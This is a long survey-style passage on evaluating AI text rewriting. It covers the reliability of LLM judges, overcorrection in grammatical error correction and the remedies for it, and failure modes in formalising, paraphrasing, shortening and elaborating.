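The human ratings were unreliable, which lowers any correlation with them. The raters' agreement coefficient was 0.37 for simplicity, so the average of three raters has a reliability of roughly 0.64. Even a perfect judge would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.80, the square root of 0.64. For meaning, where agreement was 0.78, the limit is about 0.96. Noise in the ratings explains part of the gap between 0.77 and 0.28, but a good judge of simplicity should still have come much closer to 0.80.

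A larger problem is that the judges barely distinguished between the criteria. Their scores for simplicity and meaning correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.25 for human scores. A judge that gives an output nearly the same score on every criterion will do reasonably well on whichever criterion varies most, which here was meaning. The judges also gave total scores between 40 and 100 to a group of sentences that people had scored below 20. Korobeynikova and colleagues found that the judges sometimes failed to penalise invented content, and gave different scores to the same text on different runs. They suspect that larger models would do better.

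Liu and colleagues used larger judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which agreed well with one another. On an older set of simplified news sentences, the judges' intraclass correlation was between 0.64 and 0.67 for each criterion, far above the human raters'. This agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues also conclude that one overall score is more reliable than three separate ones, but the evidence is weak. The judges' agreement on the news sentences was 0.66 for the overall score and 0.67, 0.65 and 0.64 for the separate ones.

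### Amazon's pipeline for writing assistants

WRAVAL, which Benedict and colleagues built at Amazon, tests small models on nine kinds of rewriting, including shortening, elaborating and proofreading. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes about 100 source texts for each kind of request, from prompts such as "generate data that could be turned more professional".
2. The models under test rewrite them.
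3. A larger model judges each rewrite for accuracy, completeness, coherence and conciseness, on a three-point scale with a definition for each point. It gives reasons and a score.
4. People rate the rewrites by how ready they are to use, so that developers can see whether to trust the judge.

Generating the source texts makes it easy to test a new kind of request, but the texts can be odd. One task is to make "I was feelin' myself in that outfit, bruh, no lie" professional, which few people would want to do. Benedict and colleagues also found that different models tend to generate similar texts, so changing the generator adds less variety than one might expect.

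The researchers tried two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as judge with identical prompts. Sonnet 3.5 took off marks for the spacing around emoji and treated "good morning" and "Hey" as different in meaning. Sonnet 3 was more lenient, and its scores were closer to the standards of Amazon's product and quality teams. If a team switched versions between two tests, the systems would seem to get better or worse even if they hadn't changed. The lenient judge isn't always preferable, because the difference between "good morning" and "Hey" matters a lot in a formal email.

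The judge also gave high marks to some outputs that were not rewrites. When a small Qwen model was asked to make "Could you please turn on the fan?" more casual, it replied that it would turn on the fan. The judge gave this reply the full 3 points, more than the 2.5 it gave to a clumsy rewrite of the outfit sentence. None of the four criteria covers this mistake, so Benedict and colleagues added a second judge that only decides whether the output is a rewrite. They report that the first judge and the human raters mostly agreed, apart from these replies.

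They also recommend a judge that is independent of the models that write the source texts and the rewrites. Their own comparison does not fully follow this advice, because it includes two Claude Haiku models, which are made by the same company as Sonnet. Liu and colleagues left Llama models off their panel of judges because Llama models had written the simplifications.

### Microsoft's pipeline with one model in three roles

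The overlap was much greater in the Microsoft study of short rewrites by Tadimeti and colleagues. They had GPT-5-Chat reword text boxes from public slide decks, which produced 93,000 pairs for training Phi Silica, a 3.3-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. GPT-5-Chat therefore generated Phi Silica's training data, competed against it in the evaluation, and judged the results.

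The researchers first had people rate rewrites. The raters accepted new words and a new word order but objected strongly to small changes of fact or intent. The researchers then adjusted the rubric until the judge's scores followed the same pattern on a separate set of rated rewrites, though they give no figure for the final agreement. The judge scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on five qualities, with the identity of the model that wrote it hidden, and also compared rewrites in pairs.

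| Quality | Phi Silica before training | Phi Silica after training | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| Nothing invented | 4.27 | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| Tone | 4.10 | 4.52 | 4.49 |
| Novelty | 3.59 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| Fluency | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.98 |

Leaving out novelty, the trained model's scores total 19.17 and GPT-5-Chat's total 19.20. In pairwise comparisons, however, GPT-5-Chat won 64% of the time and the trained model 30%, with 6% ties. Novelty probably doesn't explain this gap, since Phi Silica scored highest for novelty before training, when it lost most often. The study doesn't show whether the pairwise comparisons pick up real differences that a five-point scale misses or the judge favours its own wording.

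The overlapping roles could bias the results in opposite directions, and the net effect is unknown. If GPT-5-Chat favours its own style, its win rate as an opponent is too high. But Phi Silica was trained to imitate that style, so some of its gain may reflect resemblance to the judge rather than better rewriting.

GPT-5-Chat is both teacher and judge, so it may also make a change of meaning in the first role and overlook it in the second. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model rewrote a slide reading "Interchangeable, Not Interchangeable, New for Old, Old for New" as "Exchangeable, Incompatible, Replacement, Upgrade". Tadimeti and colleagues praise the rewrite for its expressive vocabulary, but two parts that are not interchangeable can still be compatible, and the new version no longer makes clear which part replaces which. A judge from another company, or human ratings of a sample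 of the final outputs, would have been a useful check.

### The Semantic Audit

Researchers can find out which errors a judge misses by planting an error and seeing whether the judge catches it. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) used this method, called Semantic Audit, to test whether judges notice small changes in how strong a claim is. The test has 80 English passages of 47 to 262 words. In each, Kaliutau changed one expression of certainty (40 passages), frequency or quantity (29) or precision (11). For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent water". A measurement of 1.49% would fit the original but contradict the new version.

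Four models judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the original, under three conditions:

- **Edit alone.** Only the planted change differs from the source passage.
- **Broader rewrite.** Another model has reworded everything else, but the sentence with the planted change stays exactly the same. Apart from that sentence, only about a fifth of the wording typically matches the source.
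- **Broader rewrite with checklist.** The passages are the same as in the broader rewrite, but the prompt also tells the judge to check every factual claim, qualification, negation, degree of certainty, frequency, scope and causal claim. It adds that a change in any of these makes the rewrite unacceptable, even if the gist is the same.

Each prompt also included two controls. The judge should accept one, which differed from the source only in its heading, and reject the other, which contradicted the source. The table shows how many altered passages each judge wrongly approved. The totals vary because some calls failed.

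| Judge | Edit alone | Broader rewrite | Broader rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

For passages with a valid verdict in both conditions, judges wrongly approved edits more often inside a broader rewrite than alone, by between 23 percentage points (GLM) and 60 points (DeepSeek). No judge approved an edit alone but rejected it inside the broader rewrite. The checklist cut wrong approvals by between 24 points (GLM) and 76 points (DeepSeek).

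A judge can find a single changed word by comparing two texts word by word, but in a rewrite nearly every word differs, so the judge has to decide which differences matter. One passage said "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the altered version changed "often" to "always". When this was the only edit, DeepSeek rejected it because it changed the claim. When the same edit appeared inside a rewrite, DeepSeek approved the passage and described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the passage and cited the change.

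A review of 24 rewrites found that the rewriting model had made at least one other possible change in meaning in 20 of them. The rise in approvals is more striking because the judges had these extra reasons to reject the rewrites. But some rejections with the checklist may have been for these other changes, not the planted one.

The audit also can't measure how often the checklist leads a judge to reject good rewrites, because it includes no thorough paraphrase known to be faithful. A judge that rejected everything except near-copies would get a perfect score. The checklist may have made GLM too strict, since GLM accepted 74 of 78 heading controls without it and 69 of 77 with it. Developers should test such a checklist on paraphrases that people have approved before using it.

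### When a judge can replace raters

A judge is most useful for comparing systems that differ clearly. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), people and a judge scored three methods of rewriting text to have a neutral point of view on the same 40 cases. People gave higher scores than the judge, but both ranked the methods in the same order. This was an easy comparison because the best method led the worst by 27.5 points in the human scores. For two good systems a few points apart, the near-chance results on pairs of fluent corrections are a better guide.

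Before relying on a judge, a team can compare it with a human rater by leaving one person out of a panel and measuring how well that person and the judge each agree with the rest. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) did this for three collections of texts about software, separating the items on which people agreed from those they disputed. Overall, the best judges from the original studies agreed with the rest of the panel less than the left-out person did, and newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were not consistently better. The result may not hold for everyday rewriting, but the procedure would work there too.

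The panel has to consist of the right people. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowd workers. The crowd workers' average ratings were reliable, so they seem to have valued different things from the experts. A judge that matches linguists' ratings of simplified text may therefore be a poor substitute for ratings by the language learners who will read it.

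When a single bad rewrite can do harm, as in a leaflet about medicine, a judge can screen the outputs, but its verdict shouldn't be final. People should read the outputs it rejects and a random sample of those it approves. If they check 100 approved rewrites and find no change of meaning, the true rate of such changes among all approved rewrites is probably below 3%. That may be good enough for messages between friends, but up to 30 leaflets in every thousand could still be faulty.

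## Proofreading: what the tests show

Large language models find most of the errors in a text but also change wording that was fine, so they have high recall and low precision. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested this on BEA-2019, the 2019 competition's test set of 4,477 sentences, mostly from learners' essays. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro to fix all grammatical and spelling errors in each sentence, and to return a copy if it found none. Their figures imply a recall of about 74% and a precision of about 53%. For every 100 corrections in the reference rewrites, the model made about 74, plus about 65 changes that the references don't contain.

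Older models made many more such changes. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) lists a 2023 result for GPT-3.5 on the same test set, with 70% recall but only 35% precision. That is about 130 extra changes for every 100 corrections in the references. The prompts differed, but models seem to have reduced extra changes much faster than they have improved at finding errors. Small specialised systems have the opposite weakness. EditScorer, for example, has 81% precision but only 56% recall.

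Some of the extra changes are valid corrections, and others are overcorrections. If a learner writes "I borrow two books yesterday" and the reference has "borrowed", a system that writes "took out" has fixed a real error with different wording. If it also changes "hard" to "difficult", it has altered correct text. *JELV* counts these two kinds of change separately so that each can have its own penalty, but most published scores treat them alike.

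### Current scores

The table shows F0.5 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The first four rows come from Karpo and Chernodub, who used general models from early 2026 without further training. The last two come from *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) and are for smaller models trained on corrected text.

| Model | Set-up | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-2019 |
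|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Detailed prompt | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Detailed prompt | 66.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | Detailed prompt | 62.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | Refined prompt | 67.1 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Trained on corrections | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Trained on corrections | 68.9 | 78.7 |

With only the plain request, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1-Pro scored 48 on CoNLL-2014 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61, so the prompt matters more than the choice of model. On BEA-2019, the best prompted model is within half a point of the best trained one. Karpo and Chernodub ran each set-up only once, so the two are effectively tied. Combinations of systems do better. Park and colleagues reached 81.2 on BEA-2019 by combining eight.

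On CoNLL-2014, these scores are higher than people get. Bryant and Ng found that a native speaker averages 57 when scored against the corrections of two others. A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to proofread better than a careful native speaker, so a more plausible explanation is that developers have trained and tuned systems to match the habits of the correctors who wrote the references. For example, Staruch and colleagues trained Gemma 2 partly on essays from the same collection as the BEA-2019 test.

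On JFLEG, which allows fluency edits, unchanged sentences have a GLEU score of 40.5, and a human correction scores 62.4 on average against the other human corrections. Staruch and colleagues list 65.0 for GPT-4 in 2023, and their own Gemma 2 models score between 62 and 64 despite being trained for minimal edits. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) reports 62.6 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 without that training, using four examples in the prompt. Many models now match or beat the average human correction, so JFLEG is of little use for comparing good systems.

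### Remedies for overcorrection

Developers can adjust how cautious a model is through training. In the last stage of training, Staruch and colleagues gave Gemma 2 only sentences that needed no correction. By varying how strongly the model learned from these, they could raise its precision from 66% to 80%, while its recall fell from 58% to 25%. But many users can't train a large model, and companies don't release the weights of the strongest ones.

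Three other remedies leave the large model unmodified. The table converts their precision and recall on BEA-2019 into the number of changes per 100 corrections in the references.

| Remedy | Large model | Changes that match | Other changes | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting among samples | Qwen3 8B | 63 → 54 | 52 → 19 | 56.3 → 68.7 |
| Batches and refined prompt | Gemini 3.1-Pro | 74 → 66 | 65 → 14 | 56.5 → 78.3 |
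| Overcorrecting, then filtering | GPT-3.5 | 69 → 68 | 64 → 19 | 54.6 → 75.7 |

#### Voting among samples

Goto and colleagues assumed that a model fixes a real error in much the same way every time, while its stylistic changes vary from one attempt to the next. Their method has three steps:

1. The model corrects the same sentence eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program lists the edits in each version and counts how many versions contain each edit.
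3. The program keeps only the edits that reach a threshold, such as seven versions out of eight, and applies them to the source sentence.

One learner wrote that students "can not get away from the sunshine, beach, and travelling" when "the semester start". The reference changes "start" to "starts" and "get away from" to "get over". In a single attempt, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made the first change, but it also contracted "can not", put "the" before "beach", switched "travelling" to the American spelling and added unrelated text at the end. With a threshold of two, the unrelated text disappeared. With a threshold of seven, only the change to "starts" remained.

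Even without the unrelated text, the single attempt has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/2, for an F0.5 of 0.28. The version whose only correction is "starts" scores 0.83. It loses the remaining points because it keeps "get away from", which the human corrector changed to "get over". "Get away from" is correct English and arguably closer to what the learner meant, so the human corrector seems to have overcorrected.

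Goto and colleagues found that edits appearing in more versions tended to have higher precision, which supports their assumption. The method also made the results less dependent on the prompt. However, the model has to write every sentence eight times, and voting also removes some correct edits. The method helps little when a text needs many changes. On JFLEG, Gemma 2 gained only 0.2 points and Qwen3 0.9. Llama gained 22, but its single attempts had scored below the unchanged sentences, probably because of added text like that in the example. On a German set that needs many corrections, F0.5 fell for all three models tested.

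#### Longer batches and named error types

Karpo and Chernodub changed the input instead:

1. The prompt tells the model to make only minimal edits and not to paraphrase.
2. It lists 25 types of error, such as wrong articles and missing punctuation, with an example of each, and rules out any other change. Eight sample corrections follow.
3. The user sends several unrelated sentences at once as a numbered list, and the model returns a numbered list of corrections.
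4. An AI agent studies the mistakes on a practice set and proposes one change to the prompt at a time, keeping it only if the score rises.

Karpo and Chernodub sent sentences in batches to save time and money, but noticed that the models then left more of them unchanged. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of the practice sentences unchanged when given one at a time, and 51% when given 120 at once. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 44% to 81%. Staruch and colleagues found that only about a third of these sentences need no correction, so a model that leaves half of them unchanged is missing errors. As batches grew, precision rose and recall fell. For the strongest models, batches of 15 gave the best balance.

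It is unclear why batches have this effect. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model attends less to style when it has many sentences to process, but they didn't test this. An automatic fluency score fell as the batches grew, so some of the lost changes had probably improved fluency.

In tests with one sentence at a time, the list of error types raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but lowered those of the other five models. The refined prompt that raised Gemini 3.1-Pro's score to 78.3 plainly describes what to fix and what to leave alone, and omits both the list and open-ended matters of word choice. Refining the prompts on essays from the BEA-2019 collection may have adapted them to that collection's correctors. On CoNLL-2014, the refined prompts slightly lowered the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and both Claude models.

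#### Overcorrecting, then filtering

Park and colleagues encourage overcorrection and then undo most of it:

1. GPT-3.5 corrects the sentence with a prompt that tells it to "find as many errors as you can". The researchers took an existing prompt and removed its request to keep the sentence structure.
2. A small model with 770 million parameters reads the source sentence and GPT-3.5's version together, and writes the final correction.

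The small model learns from two target answers for each training sentence. The first is GPT-3.5's output with every change that doesn't match the human reference reverted to the source text, which teaches the small model to undo needless changes. The second is the human reference itself, which also teaches it to fix errors that GPT-3.5 missed. Training on both gave an F0.5 of 75.7 on BEA-2019, compared with 73.0 for the references alone and 74.7 for the partly reverted outputs alone.

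Of the three remedies, this one loses the fewest good corrections, but its filter needs training on corrected essays and may not work as well on other texts. On CoNLL-2014 the method scored 65.1, while a similar small model without the overcorrection step had already reached 67.8. An older chatbot can't replace the trained filter. When GPT-4o mini or GPT-4 Turbo did the filtering, recall rose but precision fell further. Karpo and Chernodub's results suggest that a 2026 model with a strict prompt might do better.

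### Texts with few errors

All these scores come from essays. CWEB, a collection of web pages with few errors, is a harder test of whether a system leaves correct text alone. Goto and colleagues used the part drawn from ordinary commercial and personal sites.

| Model | Precision, one attempt → voting | Recall, one attempt → voting | F0.5, one attempt → voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% → 41% | 64% → 52% | 33.0 → 42.7 |
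| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% → 38% | 62% → 33% | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% → 42% | 54% → 47% | 38.5 → 42.9 |

In a single attempt, Gemma 2 made 2.4 changes that matched no reference for every one that did. Someone proofreading a web page would have to check more than three changes to find one that a human corrector had also made. Voting still left about two and a half to check, even at the strictest threshold, which kept an edit only if all eight versions contained it.

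Two of the three small specialised models in the same study did slightly better, with scores of 45 and 47, but the third scored only 41. Flachs and colleagues had already reached 48.3 in 2020 by training one of the leading systems of the time on fewer than 5,000 corrected web sentences. If the two studies scored their systems in the same way, a little training on the right kind of text helped more than several years of progress in general models of this size. Larger models may well do better, but Karpo and Chernodub tested their larger models only on essays.

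Flachs and colleagues also give a reason why correct prose is so difficult for proofreading systems. A language model estimates how likely each word is, but an unlikely word, which is often a mistake in a learner's essay, is often just a less common choice in good prose. Their test system, which replaced unlikely wording with likelier wording, changed "All types of work are callings to individuals" to "All types of work are called to individuals" and "That is actually kind of fun!" to "That was actually kind of fun!". Both changes made the text more probable, but the first ruins the sentence and the second may be false.

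The two people who corrected CWEB often disagreed about which sentences contained an error, with a kappa of 0.44 on the ordinary sites and 0.39 on the rest, mostly government and university sites. Some of the models' apparent false corrections may therefore fix real errors that one or both people missed.

### Disobedient models or narrow references

Language models' low precision may arise because they rewrite text when the user asked only for corrections, or because they correct well but the references include too few of the valid corrections.

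The kinds of changes that models make fit the first reading. The plain request was for Gemini 3.1-Pro to copy any sentence without errors, and changing "travelling" to "traveling" corrects nothing. A missing adjective is rarely a grammatical error, and *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* reports that more than half of the adverbs and adjectives GPT-4o inserted after training on corrected essays were false changes, compared with only 7% of its spelling corrections.

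But models make some of these unrequested edits because the request is vague. "Fix all errors" doesn't specify whether an awkward phrase counts as an error. When Karpo and Chernodub spelled out what to leave alone, the same model's precision rose from 53% to 82%, which suggests it could already tell errors from matters of style.

There is also strong evidence that the references are too narrow. Of 1,730 changes in which the trained GPT-4o differed from the reference, judges preferred the model's version in 36%, the reference in 26%, and called the two equally good in 38%. This model had already been trained to avoid unnecessary changes, so a chatbot given a plain request might not do as well. Some references also miss real errors, and a system that fixes them loses points. Staruch and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of the corrected sentences in the BEA-2019 practice set still contain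 an error.

*JELV* reports a less favourable result. Three experts judged 1,118 edits that had been counted as wrong against the references for CoNLL-2014 sentences. The totals for the whole collection imply that at most 56% of these edits were valid, meaning that they were grammatical, kept the meaning and made the sentence more fluent. Scoring against references therefore penalises many good edits, but a large share of the edits it penalises are bad.

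Another way to test the references is to write new ones based on the system's output. In *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2021) had people correct the output instead of the source text, so the references kept the system's wording wherever it was acceptable. Scores rose by 20 to 40 points. In *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, Rozovskaya and Roth (2026) used language models to write such references in 12 languages. With these references, GPT-4 beat specialised systems in almost every language, though it trails them on the standard test.

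However, this method measures whether the final text is correct, so it can't detect harmless overcorrection. If a system changes "hard" to "difficult", the person correcting its output has no reason to change it back, and the system isn't penalised. The standard test does measure, imperfectly, whether a system leaves correct text alone. GPT-4 can therefore produce the best final text and still overcorrect. The same limit applies to the human rankings in SEEDA, where GPT-3.5 came second. *GPT-3.5 for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) acknowledges that the field lacks a good measure of whether a model corrects errors or rewrites the text.

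*Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) shows that the standard test also rewards systems for leaving errors alone, even errors they could correct properly, when it has too few references, because any valid correction may be missing from the list. Developers who tune remedies to raise F0.5 face the same incentive, so their remedies remove some good corrections that the references lack as well as needless changes.

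### What the user wants

For a language learner, minimal edits are usually best. If a tool rewrites the whole sentence, the learner can't tell which changes fixed mistakes and which were matters of style, and a false correction may teach a rule that doesn't exist. This is why the competitions gave precision more weight. Park and colleagues argue that recall matters too, because a learner can't learn from a mistake that the tool misses. A tool could meet both needs by marking corrections and style suggestions separately.

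An author with a finished chapter has more to lose from a needless change, because most of the sentences are already as the author wants them. The author will also want to accept or reject each change individually, which is hard when the changes depend on one another. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, studied edits that make arguments more civil and observed that models scatter interdependent changes across a sentence, while people tend to keep related changes together in one edit. If one change alters a verb and another alters the noun it agrees with, accepting only one creates an error. An author would therefore do better with a high-precision system, even if it misses some typos.

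Someone writing to a landlord in a second language probably just wants the message to sound natural. A fuller rewrite is then often better, as long as it keeps the meaning. Rewrites can change the meaning even when the user asks only for grammar fixes. JFLEG and human rankings are better guides for this user than CoNLL-2014 or BEA-2019.

One model can serve all these users if its caution is adjustable. In Goto and colleagues' tests, the best threshold was all eight votes for web pages, six to eight for BEA-2019 essays and one to three for JFLEG. Once the model has written its eight versions, changing the threshold takes almost no computation, so a proofreading tool could let the user set it with a slider.

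## Formalising, paraphrasing, shortening and elaborating: what the tests show

Formalising, paraphrasing, shortening and elaborating always require changes, unlike proofreading, where leaving a sentence alone is often correct. A system can fail at these four tasks by changing too little or by changing the content along with the wording. Few studies count both kinds of failure. Researchers have published a mixture of labelled errors, automatic scores and single examples, much of it about small or older models.

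### Formalising

Formal rewrites are often stiff. For models that had not been trained to follow instructions, Zhu and colleagues provided a few sample rewrites to imitate. One sample formalises a student's excited commentary on finishing an essay. It changes "I'm done" to "my task is complete", "Keep going, Mitch!" to "Maintain your focus, Mitch" and "This is crazy" to "This is a deranged undertaking". Each phrase is more formal than the original, but hardly anyone writes like this, and "deranged" is much harsher than "crazy" was here.

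The sample also changes the content. The student has "ninety-seven" words left to write and wonders why "ninety" keeps coming out misspelled. The formal version has "97", so the question refers to a word that is no longer there. The student was panicking about the spelling of "panicking", but the formal version has an "inability to spell", which is a different problem. A model that imitates this sample will also learn its faults.

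Some of the stiffness comes from the instructions. Shu and colleagues told the writers of their formal rewrites to avoid "expressing subjective opinions". Following this instruction means cutting phrases such as "I think" and "I'm afraid", which often express the writer's doubt or regret. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that models similarly cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when they revise essays.

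A reader can sometimes work out the original tone of a rewritten message. If a model always makes messages one step calmer, so that furious ones sound annoyed and annoyed ones sound mildly disappointed, a reader who knows this can tell how the writer felt. But if furious and annoyed messages both come out as "I would like to raise a concern", the reader can't tell whether the writer was furious or annoyed.

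*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) builds a test around this difference. Four models polish messages, and three of them also handle more specific requests to correct the grammar, to sound more professional, and to preserve the writer's exact tone, including any anger, sarcasm or distress. Another language model, told that an assistant may have changed the tone, then judges from the results what the original writer felt. If it still gets this wrong, the polishing has probably removed the information.

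Small models fail more crudely. Benedict and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to make "That movie was a whole vibe, fam" professional. It replied to the message instead, with "I appreciate your feedback" and an offer to discuss the film. When it attempted a rewrite, it turned "I was feelin' myself in that outfit, bruh, no lie" into "I was feeling self-assured in that outfit, man, no lie", which mixes formal wording with slang.

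Automatic checks can miss such failures. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) tested formality classifiers on sentences that people had rated as clearly formal or clearly informal. One multilingual classifier labelled every sentence formal, so its accuracy was only 17.5%. It would give a perfect formality score to a system that returned slang unchanged. A classifier for a single language reached 91%, and GPT-4o reached 98% with a prompt that defined formality. These results apply only to clear cases, and many rewrites fall in between.

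Most checks on content measure how similar the rewrite is to the source text, but *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) objects that this ignores the change of style the user asked for. If "gonna" becomes "going to", the similarity drops although the content is the same. A low score may therefore mean that the system changed the meaning, or only that it changed the style as asked.

### Paraphrasing

A paraphrase can fail by copying the source text or by drifting away from it. Shu and colleagues (2023) found both problems in tests on 102 long passages. Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained to follow instructions, mostly copied. Its outputs were about two thirds as long as the passages and almost always followed from them. It scored 6 out of 100, against 43 for the best model, on a measure of overlap with the reference rewrite that counts only changed sentences. PaLM 2, which had no such training, drifted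 from the source text, with outputs three times as long as the passages and an average probability of only 0.49 that they followed from them.

Flan-PaLM had the second-highest BLEU score of the 16 models. BLEU counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference. A good paraphrase keeps many phrases from the original passage, so a copy of the passage also shares many phrases with the reference.

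A third kind of failure combines the other two. In a sample paraphrase that Zhu and colleagues put in their prompt, "aware" becomes "cognizant", "frustrated" becomes "exasperated" and "repulsive" becomes "revolting", but the long sentence in the middle stays the same. The paraphrase ends with the phrase "a not worth of one's time", which is ungrammatical. The writer seems to have replaced words using a thesaurus, and the result is harder to read than the original.

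Replacing words one at a time can also change the meaning. Tadimeti and colleagues gave Phi Silica, their small model, a slide that read "Look at your LSP's track record on obligations". Before it was trained on rewrites, the model changed "obligations" to "debts". Debts are one kind of obligation, but the slide was probably about whether a company keeps its promises. GPT-5-Chat wrote "history of meeting its commitments", which keeps the broader sense. The slide gives little context, since "LSP" could stand for a logistics, language or other service provider. A longer text would probably have made the meaning clear.

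Names are even riskier. A name usually has no synonym, so a system should copy it. Another slide is about the service structure of "A.A." (Alcoholics Anonymous). The untrained Phi Silica changed this to "Al-Anon", a separate organisation for relatives and friends of people with drinking problems. The new sentence is fluent, and a reader who didn't know the source would have no reason to doubt it. After training, the model kept "A.A.".

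Training made the model generally more cautious, probably because GPT-5-Chat wrote the training examples at the setting that gives the most predictable wording. Texts of 100 to 400 characters often benefited most, but longer ones remained difficult for a model of this size.

### Shortening

When a text is shortened, the easiest words to remove are often qualifications. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal texts, gives the example of an insurance clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. The short version reads well and states nothing false, but a customer would think the cover has no limit. The study's annotators were reluctant to call any two legal sentences equivalent, and the researchers avoided the word "perfectly" in their rating scale because of the legal risk.

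Losing a qualification can also turn one claim into another. A source sentence from Liu and colleagues reports that a study's findings "suggest a significant correlation" between long-term cannabis use and changes in mental function. In the simplified version, long-term use "might change how your brain works". The study found that the two occur together, but the simplification suggests that one may cause the other. A reader checking only for missing hedges would miss this change because "might" keeps some of the doubt.

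Wu and Arase counted such errors in the 900 simplifications by GPT-4, a version from 2023, that they had people label.

| Error | GPT-4 | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Harder word than the original | 100 | 4 |
| Meaning changed by choice of words | 75 | 176 |
| Person or thing replaced by something vague | 14 | 104 |
| Invented content | 10 | 43 |
| Meaning changed by a new structure | 8 | 15 |
| Structure harder than the original | 8 | 15 |
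| Unnecessary repetition | 0 | 7 |

GPT-4 made fewer errors of every kind except one, and most of its errors involved single words. Structural changes caused few errors, but those errors could be serious. In one source sentence, a football club hired a famous Colombian trainer, Francisco Maturana, and then Julio César Falcioni. A simplification merged them into "two famous Colombian trainers", which gives Falcioni a nationality and a reputation that aren't in the source.

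The labels don't capture some losses that a reader would notice. In one source sentence, Barack Obama says that children still fall short of their potential, even if no mobs with "bricks and bottles" keep young black women out of higher education. GPT-4 replaced the mobs with "threats" and dropped the young black women. Wu and Arase present this as a success because the older system had deleted the first half of the sentence. GPT-4's version keeps the main claim but loses the history Obama was alluding to.

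Shorter texts are not always simpler. Huber and Niklaus (2025) found in *CLEAR* that models asked to improve arguments shortened them but used longer words and merged sentences.

#### How much to cut

Systems differ widely in how much they cut when the user doesn't say how short a text should be. On Shu and colleagues' shortening items, models trained to follow instructions kept between 45% and 94% of the length, and ten of the 12 cut more than the human writers, who kept 80%. Systems that cut the same amount can also lose different amounts of content. Alpaca 13B and Rewrite-PaLM 2 both kept 65% of the length, but the average probability that the source text followed from the output was 0.95 for Alpaca and 0.82 for Rewrite-PaLM 2.

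When a user does specify a length, researchers can measure the error directly. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) divides the difference between the actual and requested word counts by the requested count. A system that writes 60 words when asked for 50 is off by 20%, as is one that writes 12 when asked for 10.

Larger models keep closer to a requested length. *BeLLMan* (2025) had models summarise 100 research papers at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. GPT-4o came closest to the targets, followed by Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Prompt wording mattered too. Of three prompts tried on Gemma, the one asking for "exactly" the target number of words worked best.

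Part of the difficulty is that models don't accurately track how much they have written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small models estimated the length of their own texts, and their errors grew as the texts got longer. Llama 3.1 8B counted words more accurately than tokens, the word pieces that models process, and also kept to word limits better than token limits. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) addresses the counting problem by having the model write countdown markers into its text as it goes, so that it doesn't have to keep count internally.

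These tests involve writing new texts or summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about shortening a user's own text. The best-known, LIFEBench, has 10,800 items with length targets from 16 to 8,192 words (*Length Value Model*, 2026). *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) found that most models were reasonably accurate below about 10,000 tokens but fell short of longer targets. Few people need to shorten a text to that length, and for a short message a program can count the words and ask the model to try again.

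### Elaborating

When asked to elaborate, systems range from adding almost nothing to adding far too much. The table shows results on the 102 elaboration items from Shu and colleagues. Forward entailment should fall when a rewrite adds information, and reverse entailment should fall when it leaves information out.

| Writer | Output length / source length | Forward entailment | Reverse entailment |
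|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 2.07 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Alpaca-PaLM 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.69 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite-PaLM 2 | 3.84 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Rewrite-PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning | 4.22 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

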